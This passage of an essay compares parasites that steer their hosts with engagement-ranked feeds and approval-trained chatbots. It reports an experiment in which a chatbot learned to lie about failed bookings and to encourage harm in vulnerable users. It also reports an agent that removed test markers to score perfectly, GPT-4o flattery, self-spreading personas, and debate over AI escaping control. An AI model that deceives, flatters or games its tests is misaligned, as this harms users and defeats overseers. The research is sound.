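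These are real successes, but early protection does not seem to be the rule. In Hafer-Hahmann's analysis, hosts with only immature worms were on average about as easy to catch as uninfected ones, although they were predicted to be clearly harder to catch. The evidence was much stronger for the prediction that mature worms make their hosts easier to catch.

We also don't need the intentional stance to make these predictions. Godfrey-Smith recommends imagining a population, adding a mutation and asking what would happen to the mutation. One that made young tapeworms protect their copepods would spread wherever the benefits of protection outweighed the drawbacks. Asking what the worm "wants" gets the same answer faster, but it leaves out whether such a mutation ever arose and what its drawbacks were.

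This omission may explain why young tapeworm larvae do not prevail over older ones in the same copepod, even though rational agents with more at stake would. Selection may have had few chances to favor resistance in the young larvae.

### Predictions in new conditions

A rational *Toxoplasma* would make mice less afraid of cats without changing their fear of other predators. But in Boillat and colleagues' experiment, infected mice also lost some of their fear of a rat and an experimenter's hand. Someone who knew only that the infection had inflamed much of the brain would have been more likely to predict this. We could keep the intentional account by supposing that *Toxoplasma* wants to reach a cat but can only do so crudely. This may be true, since general boldness can help the parasite reach a cat. But if we can adjust the parasite's beliefs, wants and abilities after seeing the result,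 the result does not test the account.

Describing the parasite as if it had intentions fails more clearly for hairworms in mantids. If the worm wants water, its host should not end up on a dry road, yet infected mantids walk onto asphalt because it reflects polarized light. Saying that the mantid wants polarized light gives the right prediction, but we would know to say this only from experiments on what attracts infected mantids, so the prediction would come from our knowledge of the mechanism.

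Okasha discusses the distinction between a behavior's goal and its function. Plankton move up and down each day, and experiments with artificial light can show that they are keeping the light around them roughly constant. In one sense of the word, that is the goal of the movement. Its function, or the reason selection favored it, is probably something that goes with the light level, such as avoiding predators. If someone put a lamp over the water, the plankton would respond to it whether or not this kept them safe. Likewise, the function of an infected mantid's behavior is to get the worm to water, but how the mantid moves depends on the light.

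Dennett's own account allows for this. In *Comment on Boudry*, he borrows a distinction from the biologist David McFarland between what would serve an animal's genes and what the animal's machinery actually makes it pursue. The second matches the first "when all goes well". For a parasite, that mostly means in conditions like those in which its ancestors evolved. A new road, drug or predator can make the two differ, and we cannot predict from the rationale alone how the infected animal will respond.

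The rationale may be a better guide to how parasites evolve over many generations, provided that suitable variants appear.

### Whether a predictable parasite is an agent

On Dennett's view, a parasite is an agent to the extent that we can usefully predict its behavior by treating it as one. He thinks looking for a "principled" line between things that really have beliefs and things that only behave as if they did is a mistake. Veit explains that, for Dennett, a thermostat and an adult human differ only in complexity. A tapeworm that protects its copepod and later exposes it would then be a very simple agent, and there would be no further fact about whether it really wants to get into a fish.

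Others answer that an agent needs something inside it that represents the goal and helps to produce the behavior. Okasha describes two tests by the psychologist Anthony Dickinson. In the first, researchers teach a rat to press a lever for food and then put it off the food. If it keeps pressing, the pressing is only a habit. In the second, a different action starts to produce the food, and the rat has to learn this. Rats pass both tests, according to Dickinson, but nothing biologists know about tapeworm larvae suggests that the larvae would. Okasha thinks the second test is too strict, but he warns that simple mechanisms can look like planning. Experiments show that *Portia* spiders, which seem to plan detours toward their prey, choose each direction by a simple rule about horizontal lines in view.

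A few philosophers, such as Alex Rosenberg, argue that there are no purposes anywhere in nature, even in human thought. If they are right, neither parasites nor the biologists who study them are agents.

Okasha accepts that Dennett may be right that there is no sharp line, but points out that there can still be clear cases on either side. He also notes that no experiment could distinguish an animal with beliefs from one that behaved in every way as if it had them. We rarely face that problem with parasites, because their effects look like the work of an agent in familiar conditions but not in new ones. Selection on past generations explains both, so predictive success in familiar conditions is weak evidence that a parasite represents a goal.

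The intentional stance can be useful even if parasites are not agents. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett asks why we should not always prefer chemical explanations, which are more general and can be more precise. One answer he considers is that we often don't have them. Biologists can ask what a young tapeworm's effect on a copepod is for without knowing its chemistry, and this gives them a reason to compare the behavior of infected copepods before and after the worm can infect a fish. But to predict whether infected mantids will walk onto a new parking lot, it is more useful to measure the light the lot reflects.

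## Manipulation without intent in recommender systems and chatbots

Social media feeds and chatbots can also affect people in ways that look planned but aren't. The software that chooses and ranks the items in a feed is called a recommender system. It usually ranks them by predicted engagement, which is measured by responses such as clicks, viewing time, replies and return visits. If angry posts get more replies, a feed can fill up with them even though no engineer wanted to make anyone angry.

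### How an engagement-ranked feed works

The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its main feed. According to the description that X (2026) released with the code, the feed works roughly like this:

1. The system logs what each user likes, replies to, shares and so on.
2. It gathers recent posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts from other accounts that match the user's past responses.
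3. A model predicts how likely the user is to respond to each post in each of 15 ways, from liking it to reporting it.
4. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds up the results and shows the posts with the highest scores. Blocking, muting and reporting have negative weights.

The user's responses then join the log, and engineers retrain the model on it.

The weights matter a great deal. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, cite a 2023 document in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like. Suppose a user has a 10 percent chance of liking a holiday photo and a 0.1 percent chance of replying to it, compared with 4 percent and 1 percent for an insulting post (invented figures). Counting only likes and replies, the scores are

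0.10 + 27 × 0.001 = 0.127 for the photo, and 0.04 + 27 × 0.01 = 0.31 for the insult

so the insult ranks higher, although the user is less likely to like it.

Selection acts at several points in this process. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions, and keeps the adjustments that make the predictions more accurate. Ranking selects the items with high scores, and users rarely see the rest. Creators notice what spreads and make more of it, which changes the items available for ranking. Companies also test versions of the ranking system on different groups of users and tend to keep the versions that bring users back. Whether or not these processes are Darwinian, they can favor effects on users that nobody intended.

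The log is also incomplete, because it records responses only to what the system showed. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes how this can make an error persist. If the system underestimates someone's interest in a subject, it rarely shows that subject, so the person has few chances to correct the estimate. An experiment that briefly shows more of the subject gives the system new data, and the feed may stay different after the experiment ends.

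### What would count as manipulation

In biology, manipulation is a change in host behavior that selection favored because it helps the parasite. That definition would be too broad for software, since it would include a recipe app that people keep using because it got them to cook more.

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, instead describe four elements that a definition could use:

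- Incentives: influencing people in a certain way would increase the reward the system receives in training.
- Intent: we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects its objective.
- Covertness: people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behavior, beliefs or preferences.
- Harm: people end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

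Intent in this sense does not require consciousness, and attributing it to a system does not relieve the designers of responsibility. One proposed test is whether a system would change its behavior if its actions began to have different effects. For example, a thirsty hiker leaves a dry road, while an infected mantid does not. But there is no agreed way to measure intent, and a definition of manipulation that leaves it out is too broad, because it would include a system that influenced someone once by accident while trying things at random.

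Covertness distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. In Carroll and colleagues' view, people who know about an influence are being persuaded if they agree to it and coerced if they do not. Harm is harder to establish, since it depends on what would have happened without the system. For a feed, the alternative could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no social media at all.

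### An item that changes the user's taste

A simple example shows how an incentive to change people can arise. A system can show a user one of two items. The probability that the user engages with item A stays at 0.30. For item B, it starts at 0.25 and rises by 0.01 with each showing, as the user comes to like the item, until it reaches 0.45.

Over 100 showings, A produces 100 × 0.30 = 30 engagements on average. B takes 21 showings to go from 0.25 to 0.45 and then stays there for the other 79:

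(0.25 + 0.26 + … + 0.45) + 79 × 0.45 = 7.35 + 35.55 = 42.9

A system that maximizes engagement over all 100 showings will therefore show B and change the user's taste. One that maximizes only the next click will show A every time, because 0.30 is higher than 0.25, and the user's taste will never start to change. A system has to maximize over at least 12 showings to choose B, because B's total doesn't catch up with A's until the eleventh.

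Carroll and colleagues also make the general point that optimizing over a longer period gives a system more opportunities to manipulate. They report that large platforms seemed to be considering a move to longer periods, partly to reduce clickbait. Research on this continues. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025), for example, uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for the results of its actions.

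Looking only at the next click is not a complete safeguard. Suppose the system shows B six times while trying things at random. This loses only 0.15 engagements in total and raises B's probability to 0.31, above A's. Once the system learns this, it will keep showing B.

Companies can also select for the change without noticing. Suppose two versions of a feed each optimize only for the next click, but one happens to have started showing B. In a test over 100 showings, that version will get 43 percent more engagement, so the company keeps it. Carroll and colleagues warn that repeated retraining and tuning could favor long-term manipulation in this way, even if no single version optimizes for long-term effects.

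The numbers alone do not make this manipulation, because B could be jazz, which many people learn to enjoy, or videos that make the user afraid of the neighbors.

### What audits of real feeds have found

No one knows whether any real feed has learned to change its users' tastes. The best evidence is about what feeds show and how that affects people's feelings and opinions.

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, studied 806 Twitter users in February 2023. They collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each user and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order. The table gives the difference that ranking made, in standard deviations:

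| Measure | Ranked feed compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 |
| Hostility toward political opponents | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all subjects | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

The users' choice of accounts does not explain the extra anger, because the comparison feed came from the accounts they had chosen. They also did not say they wanted more of the political tweets that the ranking selected. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed, so what people respond to can evidently differ from what they say they want.

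Ranking by what people say they want would not solve everything. When Milli and colleagues built a feed from the tweets each user rated highest, it was less angry and less partisan, mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the user's political opponents. Hostility toward those opponents stayed about the same.

### Experiments that changed the feed

The audit measured reactions to single tweets, which may not last. To find out whether feeds have longer effects, researchers have to change what people see and follow them over time. Large experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election did this, and replacing the ranked feed with the latest posts had no detectable effect on political attitudes. Three later experiments did find some effects:

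- Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, used a browser extension to move certain posts on X up or down for a week. The posts expressed antidemocratic attitudes or hostility toward the other party.
- Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, randomly assigned people to X's ranked feed or to the latest posts for seven weeks in 2023.
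- Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 US election. Some promoted constructive posts, and one added news.

| Change to the feed | People | Effect on attitudes | Effect on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | 727 | 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party | None detected |
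| More hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) | 529 | 2.5 degrees colder | None detected |
| Ranking switched on (Gauthier and colleagues) | 1,206 | 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and news | Engagement up 0.14 standard deviations |
| Ranking switched off (Gauthier and colleagues) | 3,759 | None detected | None clearly detected |
| Alternative rankings (Stray and colleagues) | 9,386 | Gap in warmth between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller | Per day, 0.32 minutes more on X, 0.37 less on Facebook, 0.20 less on Reddit |

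(The degrees are points on a scale from 0 to 100. The figures for people in the Gauthier rows include those who stayed on their original feed for comparison.)

These effects are small, and some are barely distinguishable from zero. For the people who saw fewer hostile posts, the true change could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Those people also reported less anger and sadness while using X, but not in a survey afterward. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect on partisanship or on hostility between parties. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Their participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

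Gauthier's experiment comes closest to the example of item B, because what people were shown changed what they saw later. People who switched to the ranked feed began following more conservative activists and kept following them after the ranking was turned off. This could explain why turning off the ranking has so little effect, including in the Facebook and Instagram experiments. By then, the accounts people follow already reflect what the ranking showed them.

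There are other possible explanations. People who had chosen to see the latest posts before the experiment may have been more open to influence in ways the researchers did not measure. The conservative shift may also have little to do with engagement, since a platform's ranking can reflect its owner's preferences.

Some of what a feed does may not increase engagement. Assuming that it all does would be similar to the mistake biologists made when they treated every symptom as an adaptation. In Stray's experiment, changing X's ranking increased the time people spent there, so the original ranking had not maximized it. Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more than moderate ones. Hostility in a feed could therefore be partly a by-product of promoting politics, although other research, including a field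 experiment that Stray and colleagues cite, has found that toxic posts do get more engagement.

None of these experiments could measure how ranking affects creators. A creator posts for a whole audience and has little reason to change when a few thousand people see a different feed. If creators have learned to write angrier posts because angry posts spread, even a feed of the latest posts will be angrier, and comparing a ranked feed with it will understate the effect of ranking.

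X's published code shows only part of how its recommender works. Bekavac and Mayer examined the 2025 release, about 615,000 lines, and found 13 places where the working system depends on something X had left out. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. X released a new version in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports, and added a small trained model in May. To learn whether a feed changes people's tastes, researchers would also need records of what it showed users and how their responses changed over months.

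### Chatbots trained on approval

A chatbot can learn from users' approval much as a feed learns from their clicks. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of this in simulation in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They took a small, safety-trained chatbot and had other language models play the users and rate its answers. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more of what got a thumbs-up and less of what got a thumbs-down.

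In one scenario, a user asks the chatbot to book a trip, but the booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see. Users tended to give a bad rating when the chatbot admitted the error. Over several rounds of training, the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of going. In another scenario, users describe a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and approve of answers that encourage it, so the chatbot learned to give those answers.

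Most real users would presumably reject such encouragement, so the researchers repeated the second scenario with only 2 percent of users rewarding it. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from their background information and encourage only them. This won their approval without losing that of the other 98 percent, as encouraging everyone would have. The problem is also hard to notice because nearly everyone gets good advice.

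The team tried to prevent this behavior by using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking scenario, the chatbot stopped lying about the booking but learned to steer users away from booking instead, which is harder to detect. Adding ordinary safety training improved the chatbot's scores on standard tests of flattery and toxicity but did not make it much less harmful to the vulnerable users.

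The experiment shows a clear incentive, and in some scenarios covertness and harm, but intent is uncertain. When asked to write out its reasoning, the chatbot usually justified harmful advice as good for the user, but such reasoning does not always reflect how a model arrives at an answer. The experiment also involved no real people, so it shows what training can produce if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users do.

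### Flattery outside the laboratory

OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 flattered users. OpenAI withdrew it within days and later said that a new training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. *The alignment problem is upstream of the model*, an essay written partly with AI, claims that staff had warned about the flattery, but that people who tried the update came back more often and OpenAI released it anyway. If this second-hand account is accurate, the company selected a version for its effect on users' behavior, which it could have done without anyone wanting the chatbot to flatter them.

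*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that a sycophantic chatbot can lead even a perfectly rational user into confident false beliefs. The paper calls a chatbot sycophantic if it tends to agree with users and validate their opinions.

A simpler calculation shows how a user can reason correctly from a wrong assumption about a chatbot and become overconfident. Suppose the user thinks there is an even chance that an invention works, and assumes that the chatbot is twice as likely to praise a good invention as a bad one. Each piece of praise then doubles the odds. After five, the odds are 2⁵ = 32 to 1, and the user is about 97 percent sure. But if the chatbot would have praised the invention whether or not it worked, the praise was not evidence.

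Making chatbots truthful might not be enough to prevent manipulation, because a chatbot could still mention only the facts that support the user's view. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who talks a friend out of flying by describing real, recent plane crashes.

Some users have become very confident in outlandish beliefs after long conversations with chatbots. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* reports that the Human Line Project, a group that collects such cases, had documented almost 300. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines actual conversations. In one, after a chatbot explained physics incorrectly, a user came to believe they had invented a way to see the future. In another, the chatbot compared the user to geniuses. Other users became romantically attached to a chatbot or convinced that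 it was suffering. These records show that chatbots encouraged some people's delusions, but they cannot show how common this is or how many of these people would have become delusional without a chatbot.

Researchers can use simulated users to compare chatbots under the same conditions. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) used a language model to play a trusting person interested in unusual ideas. Its instructions were to let the chatbot lead it into delusion but not to start the process. This method can show which chatbots encourage a willing person, but not how many people are willing.

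### Whether a smartphone can be a parasite

The philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks argue that smartphones can be parasites in a fairly serious sense. According to the Australian National University's *Smartphones* (2025), they think the relationship benefited both sides at first, since phones helped people keep in touch and find information. Then some apps came to serve their makers and advertisers more than their users. A person whose phone keeps them scrolling against their own wishes resembles a parasite's host.

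Brown and Brooks argue that hosts can resist parasites if they can detect exploitation and respond to it. Phone users often cannot detect it, and giving up a phone is hard for someone who relies on it for memory and navigation. In *The six-legged smart phone*, they add that companies know far more about users than users know about companies. Brown and Brooks therefore favor collective measures, such as restricting addictive features and the sale of personal data.

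The comparison leaves it unclear what the parasite is. A phone is a poor candidate because keeping its owner awake does not produce more phones. The company benefits, but its employees can foresee what an app will do, so calling the company a parasite describes ordinary exploitation by people with a plan. A ranking model is a better candidate for a parasite without a plan, because companies keep and copy models that hold users' attention, though they can also drop one that is too expensive to run.

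An item, such as a post or a video, looks most like a virus in a caterpillar. If it makes people share it, more copies soon appear, and creators may produce variations. But one post rarely has much power over anyone, and the endless scrolling that worries Brown and Brooks comes from a model choosing among thousands of posts for a company that profits from the result. A hairworm gets its host into the water and reproduces there itself, whereas here the item spreads, the model holds people's attention and the company collects the money.

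### Personas that users copied

In 2025, some chatbot users began spreading text that seemed to reproduce itself. *The Rise of Parasitic AI* (Lopez, 2025) described chatbot personas, many of them preoccupied with spirals, that persuaded users to promote them. Users posted "seeds", short prompts meant to bring out a similar persona when others pasted them into a chatbot. They also published manifestos and campaigned for AI rights. According to CivAI's *Parasitic AI*, some users pasted messages back and forth between two personas so they could talk to each other, and about 30 percent of the cases developed into some kind of project.

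This looks more like a parasite's life cycle than anything a feed does. A seed produces a persona, the persona encourages a user to post more seeds, and other people paste those into their own chatbots. A reader commenting on *The Rise of Parasitic AI* objects that the users may have thought they were helping conscious beings in trouble, which would make them misguided altruists. That may well describe their motives, but it doesn't rule out the comparison, because a bird that feeds a cuckoo chick is also behaving as a good parent would.

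A stronger objection is that the evidence is thin. It consists mostly of public posts that Lopez gathered, so the 30 percent is a share of the cases that came to light, not of chatbot users. It is often hard to tell how much of a post the chatbot wrote. Lopez traces nearly all the personas to ChatGPT, but has only circumstantial evidence linking them to GPT-4o in particular. Lopez also says that many cases were fairly harmless and that psychosis was the exception.

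The posts show that people copied these texts, but not that the texts spread because of their effects on people. *Persona Parasitology*, a later essay, draws predictions from the comparison with parasites. One is that seeds should differ in how well they spread, and that the successful ones should be better at getting people to copy them. Researchers could test part of this by pasting common seeds, rare seeds and altered versions into new chatbot accounts, then counting how often each produces a persona that asks the user to pass it on.

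## What parasites do and do not show about manipulation by AI

People who compare AI to parasites usually want to show that software could manipulate people although nobody meant it to. Written out in steps, the argument is:

1. Some parasites steer their hosts effectively.
2. They do so without representing the host or having a goal.
3. Natural selection explains this, because it kept the parasites whose effects on hosts helped them spread.
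4. Some AI systems come out of processes that keep whatever has certain effects on people.
5. So such systems may come to manipulate people without intent.

Parasites show that a process without foresight can produce manipulation, so manipulation could also arise this way in AI. How likely this is depends on how closely the processes that shape AI resemble natural selection, which we cannot learn from experiments on parasites.

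### What the parasites establish

A few good cases are enough to show that some parasites steer their hosts effectively. For example, birds ate infected killifish far more often than uninfected ones, and altering one gene in the gypsy moth virus changed where caterpillars died.

One objection is that we notice only successful parasites. Parasites whose effects on their hosts were useless or harmful to the parasite mostly disappeared before any biologist could study them, and biologists prefer to study the most dramatic of the rest. Suppose new effects on host behavior arise in 1,000 lines of parasites, and only 10 help the parasite spread. If only those 10 lines survive, every effect biologists find will be useful, although 99 percent of the effects that arose were not.

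This means we can't use parasites to estimate how often selection produces manipulation, but it doesn't weaken the claim that manipulation without a goal is possible. To estimate that rate for AI, researchers would also have to count the feeds and chatbots that companies tuned for engagement but that didn't become manipulative. Even a low rate wouldn't necessarily protect users, because they mostly encounter the versions that companies keep. If a company tries 20 versions of an app and keeps the one that people return to most, that version may be manipulative even if the other 19 were harmless.

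The claim that parasites manipulate without a goal is safest for viruses and fungi, which have no nerve cells. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels use rabies to argue that manipulating another organism does not require superior intelligence. The ant fungus is a better example because researchers have shown that it grows abnormally when the ant's body is in the wrong place, whereas nobody has proved that selection favored the aggression of rabid animals. Dennett would call even a parasite a very simple agent if treating it as one helped us predict its behavior, but the argument still works if "goal" means something inside the parasite that represents the outcome.

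It is harder to establish that selection favored a particular effect. As Starks puts it, "Benefit is not mechanism." Several explanations can remain, as they do for aphids attacked by certain small wasps. The wasps lay eggs in the aphids, and each larva kills its aphid and develops inside the hardened skin. Some of these wasp species strongly change the aphid's behavior before it dies, while others do so only when the larva is going to become dormant, or not at all. *A Parasitoid of Aphids Manipulates Host Mummification Site* argues that such differences would be surprising if the behavior were just a result of damage. But selection on aphids could also explain the behavior. An aphid colony often consists of clones, so a dying aphid that walks away may protect its genetic copies from the wasp that will emerge.

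The best direct evidence that selection can shape manipulation comes from tapeworms in copepods, where a few generations of selective breeding changed how strongly the worms affected their hosts.

### Agents that never learned the rules

Feeds and chatbots meet the fourth condition to some degree. Companies rank items by predicted responses, keep versions that bring users back and train chatbots on approval. But it is often hard to tell how much of the result comes from selection rather than from what engineers wanted.

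*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of selection on AI agents. Twenty agents received the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All used the same language model and differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. One market charged 500 units for a wrong answer, while the other charged nothing for wrong answers but one unit for every token (a word or part of a word) an agent wrote.

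When an agent went bankrupt, a language model created its replacement by rewriting the prompt of an agent chosen from the five most profitable. Neither the agents nor this model had information about how the market paid, and the agents had no memory and got no feedback.

Each market ran ten times. Accuracy rose from 37 to 94 percent where wrong answers were expensive, and fell from 37 to 10 percent where tokens were expensive. In the latter case, the average answer also shrank from 309 tokens to 160. Short answers spread because the payment rule let agents that wrote them survive longer. An agent that wrote 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in the fifth round, while one that wrote 160 lost 60 a round and lasted until the seventeenth. The surviving prompts included lines such as "You are a silent calculator".

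In a third version, the researchers removed agents at random, and accuracy went from 38 to 67 percent, a change that could be due to chance. Rewriting the prompts therefore does not by itself explain the fall to 10 percent.

Wrong answers became common, though nothing in the market rewarded them, because a model that writes less also reasons less. In the terms used for parasites, inaccuracy was a by-product of the adaptation, brevity. The experiment involved no people, so it is not evidence of manipulation. The researchers also chose a task in which they already knew that length and accuracy go together. But the experiment shows selection producing a harmful change in agents that could not have been scheming to exploit the payment rule. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest that something similar happens when training on human approval produces flattery.

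Selecting AI systems by how users respond will produce manipulation only if manipulative versions arise and do better than honest ones. If people return to a recipe app because its recipes are good, making them feel guilty for staying away may not bring them back much more often. A parasite likewise gains little from manipulating a host that the right predator would eat anyway.

### Speed and direction

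Natural selection is slow because it has to wait for useful variants and then for those variants to spread. Suppose a variant starts as one individual in a population of *N* and leaves 1 + *s* times as many offspring as its rivals. Its odds have to rise from about 1 to *N* to about *N* to 1, which is an increase by a factor of *N*². Each generation multiplies the odds by 1 + *s*, so for a small *s* the number of generations is roughly

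ln(*N*²) / *s* = (2/*s*) ln *N*

With a 1 percent advantage in a population of a million, this gives 200 × 13.8, or about 2,760 generations.

Developers usually train neural networks by gradient descent. The training software calculates, for every parameter, whether raising it slightly would improve or worsen the model's score, and then adjusts all the parameters at once. Training takes many of these small steps, but none of them depends on a helpful random mutation.

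Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, did not study gradient descent, but their mathematical model gives an idea of how much directed change can help. In their main example, the environment changes and only one individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that now works best. They measured how long the population takes to recover 99 percent of the growth it has lost:

| How the population adapts | Generations |
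|---|---|
| Selection alone | 145 |
| Selection, plus learning that offspring inherit | 22 |
| The same, plus a search in which individuals try out a variant of themselves | 6.2 |

These numbers depend on the settings. For instance, the figure of 22 generations assumes that learning closes a tenth of the remaining gap each generation. After 22 generations the gap is about a tenth of its original size, and because the loss of growth is proportional to the square of the gap, about 1 percent of the loss remains.

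Lo and Zhao also show that when the target is wrong, searching harder only gets the population to the wrong behavior sooner. They describe a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. One agent earned a perfect score on a test for made-up tool use by removing the markers that the test relied on. In Lo and Zhao's model, natural selection eventually corrects a wrong target because it depends on actual reproduction, but the closer the wrong target is to the right one, the longer the correction takes.

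If a score rewards effects on people, training could produce a manipulative method much faster than evolution could. Training can also remove such a method faster, because developers choose the score and can lower it for behavior they recognize as manipulative, while nobody sets the conditions under which a virus spreads in a forest.

### One kind of host and many people

Parasites often depend on a long history with a particular host species. The ant fungus, for example, positions its usual host more consistently than a rare one. A language model learns from text by a vast number of people, and a feed learns from all its users, so neither has to start from nothing with each new person. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* reports that Müller, Steels and Szathmáry consider the wish for affection and attention a human weak point and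 think current language models can exploit it.

Many parasites can act directly on a host's hormones and nerve cells, but a feed or chatbot has to work through what people see, hear and understand. Unlike a stung cockroach, which cannot decide to distrust the wasp, a person can distrust an app, warn others about it or delete it, but only after noticing the manipulation. People can learn to do this within days, whereas resistance to a parasite may take hundreds of generations to spread. They also have more reason to learn because they meet feeds constantly, whereas hosts that rarely meet a parasite are under weaker selection to resist it.

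AI systems may therefore affect more kinds of people than a parasite affects kinds of hosts, but have less power over each.

### Methods that can change

An infected mantid on asphalt cannot try another way to get its worm into water, but a chatbot can change its approach during a conversation. If a user doubts its praise, it can offer reasons, and if those fail, appeal to the user's feelings. Even the small chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained learned to use background information to identify which users would reward harmful encouragement. It could treat two people differently in a way that raised its training score, though this doesn't show that it represented each user in detail.

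Parasites are a poor guide to how manipulation by AI would fail. A parasite's manipulation tends to fail when conditions change because the parasite cannot adjust, but a chatbot might adjust and succeed. The same flexibility can protect users, since a chatbot that recognizes someone is becoming deluded can stop agreeing with them.

### Inspection and its limits

The main reason to expect less manipulation from AI than from parasites is that AI companies can test a model before releasing it, and can retrain it or withdraw it, as OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o. A caterpillar can't examine the virus infecting it and rewrite the gene that makes caterpillars climb.

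Testing works less well for rare behavior. Suppose a chatbot manipulates someone in one conversation out of 100,000, and testers examine 10,000 conversations. The chance that they see no manipulation is

0.99999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

If the chatbot then has ten million conversations a day, it will manipulate about 100 people daily (again, invented figures).

Imperfect control can also favor behavior that escapes it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research compares this to bacteria that evolve resistance to antibiotics. In a small example from Williams's experiment, filtering the training data led the chatbot to replace its lies about bookings with something subtler.

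### Breeders and ecosystems

A 2026 exchange in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) concerned how far people control the selection of AI. The dispute goes back to 2023, when the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems will meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection because they differ, some do better than others, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Since natural selection usually favors selfish behavior, he expected competition between companies and between countries to produce AI that deceives people and seeks power.

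The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025) that Lewontin's conditions cover two very different processes: domestication, in which people control which animals reproduce, and blind selection, in which nobody does. Dogs bred for obedience meet Lewontin's conditions, yet selection has made them less aggressive. Boudry and Friederich consider current AI domesticated, because people decide which systems to develop, release and discard.

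They add that domestication does not guarantee safety, since people also breed fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for killing. They also agree with Hendrycks that AI could become dangerous if it "went feral", copying itself and competing without human supervision. Domestication can fail in this way, and *Getting Back to Nature* reviews many animals and plants that have returned to living outside human control.

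Boudry and Friederich also object to describing domesticated things as manipulators. Saying that a cocker spaniel's genes manipulate breeders by making puppies cute explains nothing, because we already know that breeders like cute puppies.

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published a paper in PNAS on "evolvable AI", AI that can itself undergo Darwinian evolution. Their abstract, reprinted in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes a breeder scenario, in which people set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from an ecosystem scenario, in which selection arises in an open environment and people lose control. They write that selfish replication in such environments reliably leads to parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

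One of those systems is Tierra, a digital world that Tom Ray designed more than 30 years ago, in which programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processor time. As The Brighter Side of News describes, some programs evolved into parasites that skipped resource-intensive copying steps and took what they needed from their neighbors. The neighbors evolved resistance, and then other programs began exploiting the parasites. This is good evidence that software can evolve parasitism without anyone intending it. But the parasites exploited only other programs, and Tierra never left its closed environment.

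Müller, Steels and Szathmáry think the breeder scenario is risky too. Selecting AI for greater cognitive ability might help it escape from developers, whereas selecting cows for more milk doesn't help them escape from farmers. Others besides developers also select AI. After a company trains a model to be docile, a platform may favor versions that increase engagement.

Boudry answered in a letter to PNAS and expanded the argument in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. Boudry argues that having many selectors does not make selection blind, since thousands of farmers bred the crops of the Middle Ages without a common plan. Chess computers have far surpassed people without becoming harder to control. When a platform selects for engagement, the harm comes from human aims such as profit, which Boudry compares to tobacco companies designing cigarettes to be addictive. AI companies retrain models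 that show signs of deception, so deception should make a model less likely to survive.

In *Reply to Boudry*, published in July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeders can judge complex AI only by its outward behavior, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. They also think deception could give AI leverage over people, which might help it gain the ability to copy itself with inherited variation. That would make the ecosystem scenario possible. They cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting or by exploiting security flaws, but acknowledge that evolution did not produce this ability. Given the possible damage, they want regulation before the evidence is complete.

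Boudry continued the argument in *What Does AI Want?*, objecting that precaution can also do harm. For example, countries suspended a COVID vaccine over a risk of blood clots, even though COVID itself carried a greater risk of them. Boudry also argues that real deception requires a stake in the outcome, but not a conscious intention. A moth's genes have such a stake because false markings that fool predators help those genes spread, whereas the future of a chatbot already in use does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

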